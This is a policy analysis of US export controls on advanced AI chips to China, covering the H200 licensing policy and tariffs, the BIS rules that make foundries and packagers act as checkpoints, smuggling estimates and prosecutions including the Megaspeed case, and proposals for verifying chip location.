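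In August 2025, under an earlier arrangement for weaker chips such as the H20, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15 percent of their revenue from licensed sales to China. The arrangement was open to legal challenge because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the government had still not finalised it by November 2025, The Decoder reports. A tariff on imports rests on an established statute. CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* mentions the 15 percent share in its account of the H200 sales, but those chips are subject to the tariff instead.

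The difference matters most when a sale falls through. The seller owes a revenue share only once it has revenue, but the importer owes the tariff when the chip enters the United States, even if China later refuses to let the chip in. On chips worth $1 billion, the revenue share would be $150 million and the tariff $250 million, assuming customs officers value the chips at their sale price.

### The case for selling

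Huang estimated that the Chinese market could reach $50 billion in 2026. In April 2026 he called conceding it "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). He thinks that keeping American chipmakers out helps their Chinese competitors. He also doubts that inferior chips will hold China back for long, because subsidised electricity makes less efficient chips affordable to run.

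Software strengthens the argument, because a laboratory that switches from Nvidia's chips to Huawei's Ascend has to adapt and retest code written with Nvidia's CUDA platform. Once it has done that work, it has less reason to switch back. Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), an article by a former congressman, compares chip controls with earlier controls on satellites. In 1998 he voted to put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by building satellites without American parts and advertising them as free of US restrictions. He fears that chip controls will have the same effect, and that American companies will lose sales that pay for their research.

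The administration made a similar case for the H200. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, said that selling it under controlled conditions would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem" (BIS). Trump also promised benefits for jobs, manufacturing and taxpayers (ArentFox Schiff, *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*). On this view, each H200 a Chinese company buys is an order Huawei doesn't get, and the United States collects a tariff, learns who the buyer is and keeps its better chips at home.

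David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, saw early that this depended on China's cooperation. Before the rule took effect, he said China was "rejecting" the H200 and had outfoxed the American strategy, according to *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (Roy, 2026).

### The case for refusing

Opponents argue that computing power is China's main shortage in AI and that the United States should not relieve it. In a letter published by Rep. Amo's office, members of Congress say that the H200 has six times the processing power of the chips allowed by the thresholds, and cite projections that China could not match it before 2028. The first figure is about right, since the H200 has 6.7 times the TPP of an H20. The projections exaggerate China's disadvantage if they refer to TPP alone, because Huawei's Ascend 910C already has 81 percent of the H200's TPP, though only two-thirds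 of its memory bandwidth.

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated that even the reduced B30A chip would be more than twice as powerful as Huawei's best, and that clusters of B30As would let Chinese companies train large language models at scale, The Decoder reports. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, argued in a January 2025 essay that well-enforced controls were the only way to keep China from getting the millions of chips he expected the most powerful models to need by 2026 or 2027. Anthropic competes with Chinese laboratories, so it has a commercial interest in the controls, as Nvidia has in loosening them.

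The most common objection in Congress is military use. Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, told a House committee in January 2026 that H200 sales would "supercharge" China's military modernisation (The Star's *Trump administration faces backlash over Nvidia H200 AI chip sales to China* (2026)). At the Senate hearing in December, Elizabeth Warren said that she had not met a single American who wanted the Chinese military to use American AI technology against the United States (Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026)). The January rule bars military users, but customer checks do little to stop the armed forces from later using a model trained by a civilian company.

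In FDD (2026), the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, another Washington think tank, answers Huang most directly. It argues that American chips ease the strain on China while the country switches to its own. If so, sales help China through the years when its own supply is weakest, rather than making it dependent.

Much of the disagreement is about whether Beijing will let Chinese companies choose their chips. If they could choose freely, many would buy H200s, and Huawei would lose orders. But if the Chinese government guarantees Huawei's orders, every H200 adds to China's total computing power.

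### What happened to the H200s

By late December 2025, Nvidia had told Chinese clients that it hoped to deliver 40,000 to 80,000 H200 chips from stock by mid-February, according to The Japan News' *Nvidia Aims to Begin H200 Chip Shipments to China by Mid-February* (2025). Chinese officials were meanwhile discussing whether to make companies buy a fixed ratio of domestic chips with each H200. On February 24, 2026, a US export enforcement official told Congress that Nvidia had not sold any H200s to China (Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026)).

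Records released on 19 November 2026 by Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, show that companies applied to send China 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips from December 2025 to May 2026. BIS approved 879,868, or about a quarter. Tencent received approval for 150,000 chips, Alibaba for 75,000, Baidu for 43,000 and the carmaker BYD for 4,000, according to The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). Tencent's total consists of 75,000 chips from Nvidia and a similar number from AMD, and ByteDance's approvals follow the same pattern (Hindustan Times' *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (2026)). BIS may have set a ceiling of about 75,000 chips on what each supplier could sell to each buyer.

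Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) reports that Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD are on the Pentagon's 2026 list of alleged Chinese military companies, though some of the approved buyers were added only after they had received their licences. The January rule relies on the Entity List and on BIS's own definition of a military end user, and it does not exclude companies for being on the Pentagon's list. The Pentagon and BIS can therefore reach different conclusions about the same buyer.

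*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that none of the approved chips had shipped by May. In July Kessler told the House committee that deliveries had begun but were "very few" (The Standard, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*). By then the main obstacle was the Chinese government. According to a July report by The Information, cited by CNA, Chinese officials had told companies that they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in total, and should give priority to Chinese processors for inference.

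Two people told Reuters that by early November about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong. US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, but it is a separate customs territory, so chips that arrive there under an American licence still need Beijing's permission to enter the mainland. Several large Chinese internet companies had each received about 10,000, but buyers wanted far more. An eight-chip H200 server cost over 6 million yuan, or $900,000, about three times the price a year earlier.

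On 17 November Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company had sold China $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products, the family that includes the H200, in the quarter to 25 October. She said it was no longer shipping them and had left them out of its sales forecast. Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* reports that she gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. Huang had resigned on 12 November amid a scandal over his relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore customer under investigation for chip smuggling. The board reinstated him on 23 November after Trump intervened.

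The timing suggests that Nvidia wanted to reassure Washington. But Nvidia gave up little, because China had already largely refused deliveries, as Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, pointed out (The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026)).

### Whether the chip count and the revenue agree

If the $2.4 billion had paid for all 600,000 chips in Hong Kong, each would have cost $4,000, far too little for an H200. Nvidia does not publish its price for Chinese customers. The table uses two assumed prices for large orders and one retail price, the 437,350 yuan (about $65,600) per card that a university agreed to pay in October, according to EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026).

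| Price per chip | Chips for $2.4 billion | Value of 600,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| $25,000 (assumed) | 96,000 | $15.0 billion |
| $30,000 (assumed) | 80,000 | $18.0 billion |
| $65,600 (retail) | 37,000 | $39.4 billion |

The retail price includes dealers' margins during a severe shortage, so the first two rows are better guides to Nvidia's revenue. Based on those rows, the $2.4 billion represents at most 80,000 to 96,000 chips, because it covers all licensed Hopper products and may include some H20s. That fits well with reports that several companies had received about 10,000 each. At least 500,000 of the chips in Hong Kong remain unexplained.

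Earlier sales cannot account for them, because Kessler still described exports as minimal in mid-July, shortly before the quarter began. Nvidia probably had not yet recorded most of them as sales. A company books revenue when control of the goods passes to the buyer, and a contract that depends on Beijing's approval can delay that transfer. Distributors or server makers may also have bought some of the chips through other channels. Or the estimate may be wrong, since it comes from two unnamed people who could have confused chips ordered with chips delivered.

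The government has the records to settle the question. Every licensed H200 should have passed through US customs, and 600,000 of them at $25,000 each would have generated about $3.75 billion in duty. The volume cap is another check, because Nvidia could lawfully export that many only if it had sold at least 1.2 million H200s to US customers.

### What the sales say about the two arguments

The revenue argument looks weak for now. Licensed Hopper sales were about 2 percent of Nvidia's $115.8 billion in revenue that quarter, and total revenue had doubled in a year (Nvidia). A company growing that fast does not need China to pay for its research. These figures don't refute Huang's longer-term argument, because Nvidia never had the chance to compete freely for the $50 billion market he described. Beijing prevented that even after Washington gave permission.

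Beijing's instructions are a stronger reason to doubt that American chip sales would take orders from Huawei. If The Information's report is right, Chinese officials allowed American chips for training, where domestic chips are weakest, and tried to reserve inference for Chinese suppliers. That would ease China's worst shortage without giving Nvidia the part of the market where Huawei can already compete. This is much closer to FDD's account than to the administration's. Beijing's protection gave Huawei customers even while H200s were legally available, though that doesn't settle whether export controls speed up Huawei's production.

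China received perhaps a tenth of the 880,000 chips that BIS approved. Counted as H200s, the approved chips would equal about half of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025. The conditions in the January rule do not explain the shortfall, since BIS had also approved the chips that did not arrive. The small number of deliveries therefore offers opponents of the sales only limited reassurance.

The approvals also let Beijing admit H200s when Chinese companies were short of computing power and turn them away when Huawei could supply enough. Hundreds of thousands of the chips were already in Hong Kong, so Beijing could act within days. This option is more valuable because BIS licences normally last four years. If BIS continues with H200 sales, it should issue licences for smaller quantities with early expiry dates, and count undelivered chips against the buyer's next application. Refusing licences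 would remove Beijing's option altogether, and the evidence from 2026 suggests the United States would lose little revenue and even less influence over Chinese software.

### Blackwell, and the bills in Congress

The president can change the policy of refusing Blackwell sales, as he did with the H200. Several members of Congress want to put limits into law. In 2025 Senator Jim Banks, a Republican from Indiana, proposed the GAIN AI Act, which would have let American companies buy AI chips before exporters could offer them to China. Nvidia lobbied against it with White House support, and negotiators dropped it from that year's defence bill, Eastland reports. The January rule's supply certification has a similar purpose, but it relies on the exporter's own account of its orders, and BIS could remove it without a vote in Congress.

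Mast took a different approach with the AI OVERWATCH Act, which he introduced in December 2025. It would have covered chips at least as capable as the H20 (Bloomberg Government, *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump's H200 Approval*, 2025). A company would still apply to the Commerce Department, which would have to notify congressional committees at least 30 days before approving certain licences. Congress could then block a licence by enacting a joint resolution (Kasanmascheff, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*, 2026). The House Foreign Affairs Committee backed the bill by 42 votes to 2 in January 2026 (Roll Call, 2026).

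A joint resolution needs the president's signature, or a two-thirds majority in both houses to override his veto, so Congress could rarely stop a sale the president wanted. But the notice would make approvals harder to hide. By July Kessler had given Congress a confidential list of H200 applications, but the public learned the quantities only when Mast released the records in November.

Later versions of the bill go further. Eastland reports that they would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months, while Lau and colleagues describe a permanent ban on the most advanced chips and on remote access to them. On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to include the bill in the annual defence package, along with measures on chip tracking and chipmaking equipment. He was the last congressional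 leader whose approval the sponsors needed. Congress still has to pass the package, and the administration commented on the bills in November without endorsing them (The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026)).

A ban on Blackwell-class chips would stop a president from offering them to Beijing in trade talks, but it would not change what China can buy today, since BIS already refuses to license them. If the ban covers only that class, BIS could still license H200s. The length of the ban matters because Blackwell will age as the H200 has. An 18-month ban would make Congress reconsider when the chip is older, while a permanent ban would continue to block it unless Congress passed a new law or the ban's threshold rose with the technology.

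## Using foundries and packaging firms as checkpoints

A Chinese company that cannot buy a controlled accelerator can design its own and ask a foundry outside China to make it. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) lists this as one of three ways around the controls, along with smuggling chips and renting them abroad. Only a few foundries can make an advanced processor, so they are an obvious place to check, although a foundry may not know what it is making.

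### What a foundry can see

A designer sends the foundry a layout file, which describes the pattern on each layer of the die, and a statement of what the chip is for. BIS (2025) explains that these are not enough, because a chip's performance is hard to work out from its layout and the contract may forbid the foundry to analyse the file at all. If another company does the packaging, the foundry also has to take the customer's word for how many dies will go into each package and whether HBM will sit beside them.

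BIS had tried a lighter approach in October 2023, when it told foundries to treat an order as suspicious if the finished product would contain HBM and more than 50 billion transistors. But a customer could order dies with just under 50 billion transistors and have a packager join two of them. BIS also concluded that some chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors could exceed the 3A090 limits on their own. The H100 has a TPP of 15,832 with 80 billion transistors, so a chip with the same performance per transistor would need only about 24 billion to reach the 4,800 threshold.

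### The TSMC dies that reached Huawei

In October 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes chips apart, found a die made by TSMC inside Huawei's Ascend 910B accelerator. TSMC had stopped supplying Huawei in 2020 because of US restrictions. TSMC reported the discovery to the Commerce Department and halted shipments to Sophgo, a Chinese designer whose order matched the die. Sophgo denied having any business relationship with Huawei. BIS put Sophgo on the Entity List in January 2025.

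Estimates of how many dies Huawei obtained come from officials and outside analysts, not TSMC's records. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported in March 2025 that government officials put the number above 2 million. Lennart Heim, then at the research organisation RAND, estimated nearly 3 million. Huawei's later Ascend 910C combines two of these dies, so 2 million would make a million 910Cs, before any packaging losses. Their combined peak speed would equal that of about 810,000 H100s. This one failure may therefore have given Huawei computing power on a similar scale to that of all the chips BIS approved for sale to China in the first half of 2026.

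Each of the two dies in a 910C has a TPP of about 6,400, so a single die was already over the limit. TSMC could have recognised a controlled chip without knowing how it would be packaged, as long as it had a truthful performance figure.

### How US rules reach a chip made in Taiwan

TSMC has to follow US rules even for dies that never enter the United States because of the foreign direct product rule, which a company applies in four steps:

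1. It checks whether the US technology, software or equipment used in production brings the item under the rule. A "direct product" is the immediate product of using the technology or software, as Mondaq's *New Rules Further Restrict China's Access To Semiconductor Technology* explains. The item need not contain any American parts, as Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory* stresses.
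2. It checks whether the item is of a type that the rule covers. There are several versions of the rule, and the one for advanced computing covers 3A090 chips.
3. It checks the destination and the parties. The advanced computing version applies worldwide, and BIS kept that scope in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Other versions apply only when certain listed companies, such as Huawei, are involved.
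4. If the item meets all these tests, it is subject to the EAR. The company then looks up whether this particular shipment needs a licence, and many do not.

A chip subject to the EAR remains so after a foreign manufacturer builds it into a server (National Law Review, 2026). BIS considers it extremely challenging to make chips above the 3A090 limits without American tools and software.

### The January 2025 presumption

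Since January 2025, foundries and packaging firms (OSATs) have not been allowed to rely on an unvetted customer's claims about a chip. Before exporting or transferring a logic chip made with a 16/14-nanometre or finer process, or with non-planar transistors, they must presume that it falls under 3A090.a and is meant for data centres. A customer cannot mislead a foundry about whether a chip meets these criteria, because the foundry knows its own process. The presumption applies only to foundries and OSATs, so a distributor who later sells the finished chip classifies it by its actual specifications.

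The rule gave foundries and OSATs three ways to overcome the presumption:

- An approved or authorised designer provides a data sheet or statement showing that the chip's TPP and performance density keep it out of 3A090.a.
- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside Macau and Country Group D:5, and attests that the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
- An OSAT on BIS's approved list packages the chip and makes the same attestation.

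For packages without HBM, the limit rises to 35 billion transistors for shipments in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029. The text gives no higher figure for 2028, so under a literal reading the limit returns to 30 billion that year, presumably because of a drafting mistake.

The count covers every advanced logic die in the package. For each die, the company multiplies its area by the number of transistors the process can fit into a square millimetre. At 130 million per square millimetre, 30 billion transistors would take up about 231 square millimetres. This method can greatly overstate the count, so in close cases the company may use design software to estimate the count from the layout file.

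A transistor count below the limit overcomes the presumption but does not change which chips are controlled. A package with 29 billion transistors and the H100's performance per transistor would have a TPP of about 5,700, and a foundry that knew this would still have to treat the chip as 3A090.a.

### The lists and reports

BIS began with 33 approved designers, including Nvidia, AMD, Apple and Alphabet, and 24 approved OSATs, including ASE, Amkor, Samsung and TSMC. To apply, other companies must describe their ownership, any military or government ties and the chips they expect to handle, and agree to let US officials inspect their sites. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country cannot join either list.

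Authorised status is a temporary alternative for designers that BIS has not yet vetted. It is open to companies headquartered in Taiwan or in Country Group A:1 or A:5 (mainly US allies and partners), provided neither they nor their ultimate parent is located in Macau or a D:5 country. The designer must supply the foundry with information for a quarterly report to BIS listing the products and quantities sold.

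The foundry must also complete a form with 21 questions about the designer, such as whether it lacks a website, shares an address with a military facility, is overpaying, or shares senior managers with a restricted company. The foundry must investigate any "yes" it cannot explain before going ahead.

Authorised status was due to become harder to keep on 13 April 2026, but BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the date to 31 December. After that, a designer must have applied for approval to be authorised, and the status lasts only 180 days from its application. A company that applies on 31 December keeps the status until 29 June 2027. One that applied on 1 July 2026 and is still waiting loses it on 1 January 2027, so the rule penalises companies for applying early.

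### What changed in November 2026

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) introduced controls on data centres and on exports to five more countries (Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil). It also narrowed the ways to overcome the presumption. A transistor count from the foundry or packager no longer helps if the designer is located in, or has its ultimate parent in, one of those five countries or Country Groups D:1, D:4 or D:5. D:1 and D:4 list countries that raise national security or missile proliferation concerns. According to National Law Review, these designers now generally have to be approved or authorised. BIS's summary and Morrison Foerster both tie the change to the location of the designer or its parent, although Steptoe's *BIS Targets Data Center Remote Access and Imposes Steeper Requirements on Foundries* (2026) describes it as if it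 applied to every unlisted designer.

The change also affects ordinary products. Xiaomi's XRING O1, a phone processor made by TSMC, has about 19 billion transistors, so under the 2025 rule TSMC or an approved OSAT could have vouched for it. As a Chinese company, Xiaomi can be neither approved nor authorised, so TSMC now has to treat such a chip as a controlled accelerator.

BIS also added a licence requirement for 3A090.a chips, whatever their destination, if the designer is neither approved nor authorised. Holland & Knight points out that this causes immediate trouble for Israeli designers of advanced chips. Israel is in neither A:1 nor A:5, so its companies cannot become authorised while they wait for approval. An Israeli startup can apply to become an approved designer, but until BIS decides, TSMC needs a licence to deliver the startup's accelerator even to a data centre in Germany. By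 country group alone, a designer in the United Arab Emirates is better placed, because BIS announced in July 2026 that it would move the UAE into A:5.

### One order under the current test

Suppose a small company designs a processor for warehouse robots. The die measures 200 square millimetres, and TSMC would make it with a process that fits 130 million transistors per square millimetre. The company says the chip has a TPP of 600 and needs no HBM. It wants ASE to put one die in each package.

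TSMC uses American tools and an advanced process, so it must presume that the chip is a 3A090.a item. The transistor count is 200 × 130 million, or 26 billion, which is below the limit, so the outcome depends on where the designer and its parent are. The table assumes that the designer is not on the approved list and that the order ships in December 2026.

| Designer | Does its data sheet count? | Does ASE's transistor count help? | Result |
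|---|---|---|---|
| German company | Yes, if it agrees to the reports | Yes | TSMC can overcome the presumption |
| German company with a Chinese parent | No | No | TSMC must treat the chip as 3A090.a |
| Singaporean company | No | No, though it did until November | TSMC must treat the chip as 3A090.a |
| Philippine company | No | Yes | TSMC can overcome the presumption |

If the Philippine company were lying and planned to join two dies with HBM, the package would have 52 billion transistors and ASE could not make the attestation. Even if everything the Singaporean company says is true, it has to seek approval, or TSMC has to apply for a licence, for a chip with an eighth of the TPP threshold in 3A090.a.1.

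### Why packagers are well placed to check

A packager has to know where each die sits and how the dies connect, and it attaches the HBM stacks itself. A designer might fool a foundry by describing an accelerator as a robot processor, but the packager's engineers would know the description was false when they had to attach eight memory stacks. Designers would therefore need the packager's help to hide an accelerator, which is why BIS accepts attestations only from packagers it has vetted and from foundries that do the packaging themselves.

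The packager knows much less about where the chips go afterwards. It could also receive only part of an order, while the customer sends the remaining dies elsewhere. A 300-millimetre wafer holds roughly 300 dies of the size in the example, so 10,000 wafers would hold about 3 million. If ASE packaged only 2 million and reported few defects, BIS would have good reason to ask about the rest. But the quarterly reports cover only what the foundry sells to authorised designers. BIS should require approved packagers to report how many dies they receive, package and scrap, so it can compare those numbers with the foundry's shipments.

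### Cost, delay and lost business

BIS expected the 2025 rule to add 375 licence applications a year, nearly four times as many as it later expected from the H200 policy. It also predicted 1,704 other submissions taking 385 hours in total, or less than 14 minutes each. That looks far too low if companies investigate their customers properly. BIS says that most of the work falls on the few foundries able to make these chips, and that designers in Taiwan and the A:1 and A:5 countries provide the vast majority of those foundries' revenue. Most orders can therefore go ahead without a licence, but a foundry may refuse an order from a small designer elsewhere rather than apply for one.

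Delay is a stronger objection, because BIS controls how long approval takes. BIS said it moved the April deadline partly to give itself more time to process applications. A designer could still lose its authorised status after 180 days simply because BIS had not decided. BIS could fix this by letting the status last until it decides.

The November change also covers more chips than it needs to. Nvidia's V100, a data-centre accelerator from 2017, used a 12-nanometre process and nearly the largest die that a lithography machine can print, yet its TPP is only about 2,000 and its performance density about 2.5. Chips made with such old processes are unlikely to approach the 3A090.a limits. BIS would lose little by again accepting transistor counts for single-die packages without HBM made with these processes, at least for designers in the five newly controlled countries.

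Packagers in allied countries worry about losing customers. *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026) reports concern in South Korea that the November rule will hurt Samsung's foundry business and Korean OSATs, which had used the approved-packager route to quickly handle orders from designers in third countries. Some of these designers might turn to Chinese foundries and packagers.

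The 2025 rule probably had the opposite effect on packaging. A Chinese designer that wanted dies from TSMC had to have them packaged by TSMC or an approved OSAT, and no Chinese company was on the approved list. The November rule closes that route, so allied packagers lose the work as well. But a Chinese packager cannot win it by offering a lower price, because its attestation does not overcome the presumption either. The designer would also have to move its wafer production to China and accept whatever process and capacity a Chinese foundry could offer. For phone processors, that may mean losing business to China with little security benefit, but for accelerators, the purpose of the control is to make designers depend on scarcer Chinese capacity.

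## Controlling chips after they leave the United States

A Chinese company can use an advanced AI chip that BIS would never license for China if smugglers bring the chip into the country (diversion), or if a data centre in Malaysia lawfully installs it and rents it to the company over a network. Diversion is a crime, so the government's main difficulty is detecting it. Most lawyers thought renting was legal until November 2026, so there the difficulty was deciding what to prohibit. People often confuse the two because some of the same companies are involved in both, and because Nvidia's sales records would show either one as a sale to Southeast Asia.

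### How many chips smugglers bring into China

Researchers have to estimate the number of smuggled chips from the cases and sellers that come to light. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's computing power. The 90 percent confidence interval runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

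Epoch AI averages two calculations. One starts with the chips that prosecutors or journalists say left legitimate supply chains, about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It reduces that number to account for exaggerated or false allegations, then scales it up to account for undetected smuggling. Epoch AI assumes that between 10 and 80 percent of smuggling is detected, with a median of 25 percent, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. The result depends heavily on this assumption. If half the alleged chips, or 141,000, reached China, the total would be about 176,000 at 80 percent detection, 564,000 at 25 percent and 1.4 million at 10 percent. This range is close to the one from Epoch AI's full simulation of this method.

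The other calculation multiplies the number of black-market sellers in China by the volume each one handles, then adds an allowance for chips that bypass them. It gives a median of 700,000. Epoch AI took much of its data on sellers from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a Washington think tank, which had estimated that smugglers moved 140,000 chips in 2024. CNAS searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips, whose stated stocks implied a total of about 100,000 H100s. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, projected the CNAS estimate forward to 452,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. The three estimates agree fairly well, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they didn't share data.

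Customs records offer a more independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The $3.2 billion gap would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents at the prices and mix of chips in the largest American prosecution. The gap is consistent with large-scale smuggling but does not prove it, because customs services often record the same trade differently, especially when goods pass through a third port, and some of the servers may have contained no controlled chips.

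The highest recent estimate, from the research firm SemiAnalysis, is that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia hardware has reached China. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs* converts this to between 1.5 and 2.1 million chips by dividing by the rated power of a single B200 or H200. But SemiAnalysis has not published its conversion method. An eight-chip H200 server can draw about 10 kilowatts, so if the 1.5 gigawatts includes the rest of the server, it represents about 1.2 million H200s.

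At the low end, the research group C4ADS traced 50 shipments worth a total of $13.4 million through Vietnam, India and Malaysia, according to Diario TI's *Estados Unidos investiga un presunto desvío de servidores a China* (2026). C4ADS counted only what it could document from public and commercial records, so its total is a minimum for those routes and a poor guide to the overall scale of smuggling. A widely repeated figure of 276,000 chips for 2026 is based on the Institute for Progress's assumption that China would smuggle in 4 percent of planned American production, not on a measurement, according to Expansión's *Contrabando de chips genera daños de hasta 2,500 mdd* (2026).

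### What prosecutors have proved

Hao Global, a Houston company, and its founder pleaded guilty in October 2025 to exporting or trying to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s using false shipping records, according to The Cipher Brief's *How China Built AI Dominance on Stolen American Silicon*. Epoch AI counts 1,776 chips from this case, the number that the plea agreement treats as having reached China. In December 2025, Savov reported in *US detains two for allegedly smuggling $160 mn Nvidia AI chips* that prosecutors had also accused two other men of taking part.

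In the largest case, which remains unproven, federal prosecutors in New York charged three people connected with the American server maker Supermicro, including one of its founders, in March 2026. According to Diario TI, prosecutors allege that an intermediary bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, and that at least $510 million worth went to China during a few weeks in the spring of 2025. They also allege that most of the servers ordered at the defendants' direction ended up in China, so Epoch AI assumes that between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion worth did.

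In October 2026 the Justice Department arrested the owner of another company, Earthmade Computer, over servers worth more than $300 million. Authorities in Taiwan have accused nine people of arranging illegal exports of 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips. The exporters had declared Japan as the destination, but 74 of the servers reached China. In all, the Trump administration has charged 17 people in six semiconductor smuggling investigations.

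Some of the largest reported flows of chips have not led to charges. In 2023 the United States put the Chinese server maker Inspur on the Entity List. Inspur's California subsidiary changed its name to Aivres and supplied at least $5.6 billion of American technology between April 2024 and February 2026, according to a New York Times investigation summarised in IANS's *How Blacklisted Chinese Firm Gained Access To America's Latest AI Chip Tech* (2026). More than half of this was servers with Blackwell chips, which went first to Southeast Asia. The Times found that Aivres appeared to be using gaps in the law, so some of this trade may have been legal.

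### Megaspeed and Nvidia

Megaspeed, a Singapore company founded in 2023, buys Nvidia chips for data centres abroad and rents them out. Its largest customer is Alibaba. By November 2025 it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, according to reporting that Epoch AI quotes. The other 50,000 would have the computing power of about 111,000 H100s.

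Public evidence does not establish where those chips are. They may have gone to China, but they could also have been in storage or at sites that Nvidia did not count, and Epoch AI's simulation includes the possibility that none went to China. This uncertainty also affects the national estimate, because Megaspeed and Supermicro together account for almost 90 percent of the alleged diversion that Epoch AI starts from. In December 2025 Nvidia said an internal review had found no diversion, according to UA.News' *US investigates Megaspeed over suspected Nvidia chip smuggling to China*. Megaspeed says it obeys export controls.

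The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024. It asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025, and Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June. That month, BIS agents and Singaporean officers inspected Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations* reports this timeline from a joint statement by the two departments. The statement announced no charges against Megaspeed or Huang.

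Speedmatrix, a Malaysian subsidiary, received large shipments of Nvidia chips for another eight months after the "no sell" listing, according to a New York Times report cited in Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company*. Nvidia says the Commerce Department had given it permission. If both accounts are right, the government let more chips go to a group it was already investigating for diversion.

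The case became a public scandal in November 2026 with the news of Jensen Huang's affair with Alice Huang. American authorities suspect her of spying for China, and the Chinese government calls the accusation groundless. When Nvidia's board reinstated Jensen Huang after his brief resignation, it said he had been candid, and that information from government officials had convinced it that his return posed no national security risk, according to Observer's *Why Nvidia’s Board Reversed Course and Brought Jensen Huang Back as CEO* (2026). An independent inquiry into whether a foreign intelligence service had targeted him continues. Nvidia has also set up a board committee on export controls and is looking for a chief compliance officer.

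On 23 November Commerce added Megaspeed and six linked companies to the Entity List, including Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba that had lent money to Megaspeed. Alibaba says that Apex has never diverted controlled chips and that it will contest the listing, according to *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). Commerce can list a company on much weaker evidence than a court needs for a conviction, but it still took 17 months after the inspection to list these companies.

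### Inspecting chips and checking their location

An end-use check is a visit by BIS to a foreign customer to confirm that the customer exists and is using the goods as the licence or regulations require. If a company fails the check, BIS can add it to its Unverified List. Exporters can then no longer use licence exceptions to ship to that company, and they need a signed statement for each shipment. If the host government prevents BIS from completing the check for 60 days after the listing, BIS begins proceedings to move the company to the Entity List, as Diaz Trade Law's *U.S. Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)* explains.

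Inspectors can verify only what is on site the day they visit, and they can be deceived. In the Supermicro case, prosecutors allege that the defendants showed inspectors replica servers. Serial numbers help only if inspectors confirm them from the working chip, because someone can move a label to another machine. A large operator may also have tens of thousands of chips at several sites, and would have time to move them between visits.

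Location verification would let the seller or BIS check a chip's location far more often. A chip with a secret key signs a message from a trusted server nearby and sends it back, and the server times the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets a valid reply within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away, since the signal has to travel both ways. That range includes the big data centres in Johor, across the border in Malaysia, and excludes all of mainland China. A slow network can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but no network can make it seem closer.

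The method works only if the key stays inside the chip and the chip can connect to a network. A chip that stops responding might be in China, but it might also be switched off, broken or disconnected for security, so BIS would still have to investigate. Location verification also can't detect renting, since a rented chip in Johor would pass every location check.

The Chip Security Act would make such mechanisms compulsory. The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA, 2026) opposes it, arguing that the mechanisms are untested, may not be feasible and could reduce foreign trust in American chips. Those objections are stronger against a mandate for new hardware than against a timing check that uses keys already in the chip. Congress could first apply the requirement to newly exported data-centre chips and let BIS use missed replies to choose which sites to inspect. The defence package now before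 Congress includes measures on chip tracking.

### Three ways to treat other countries

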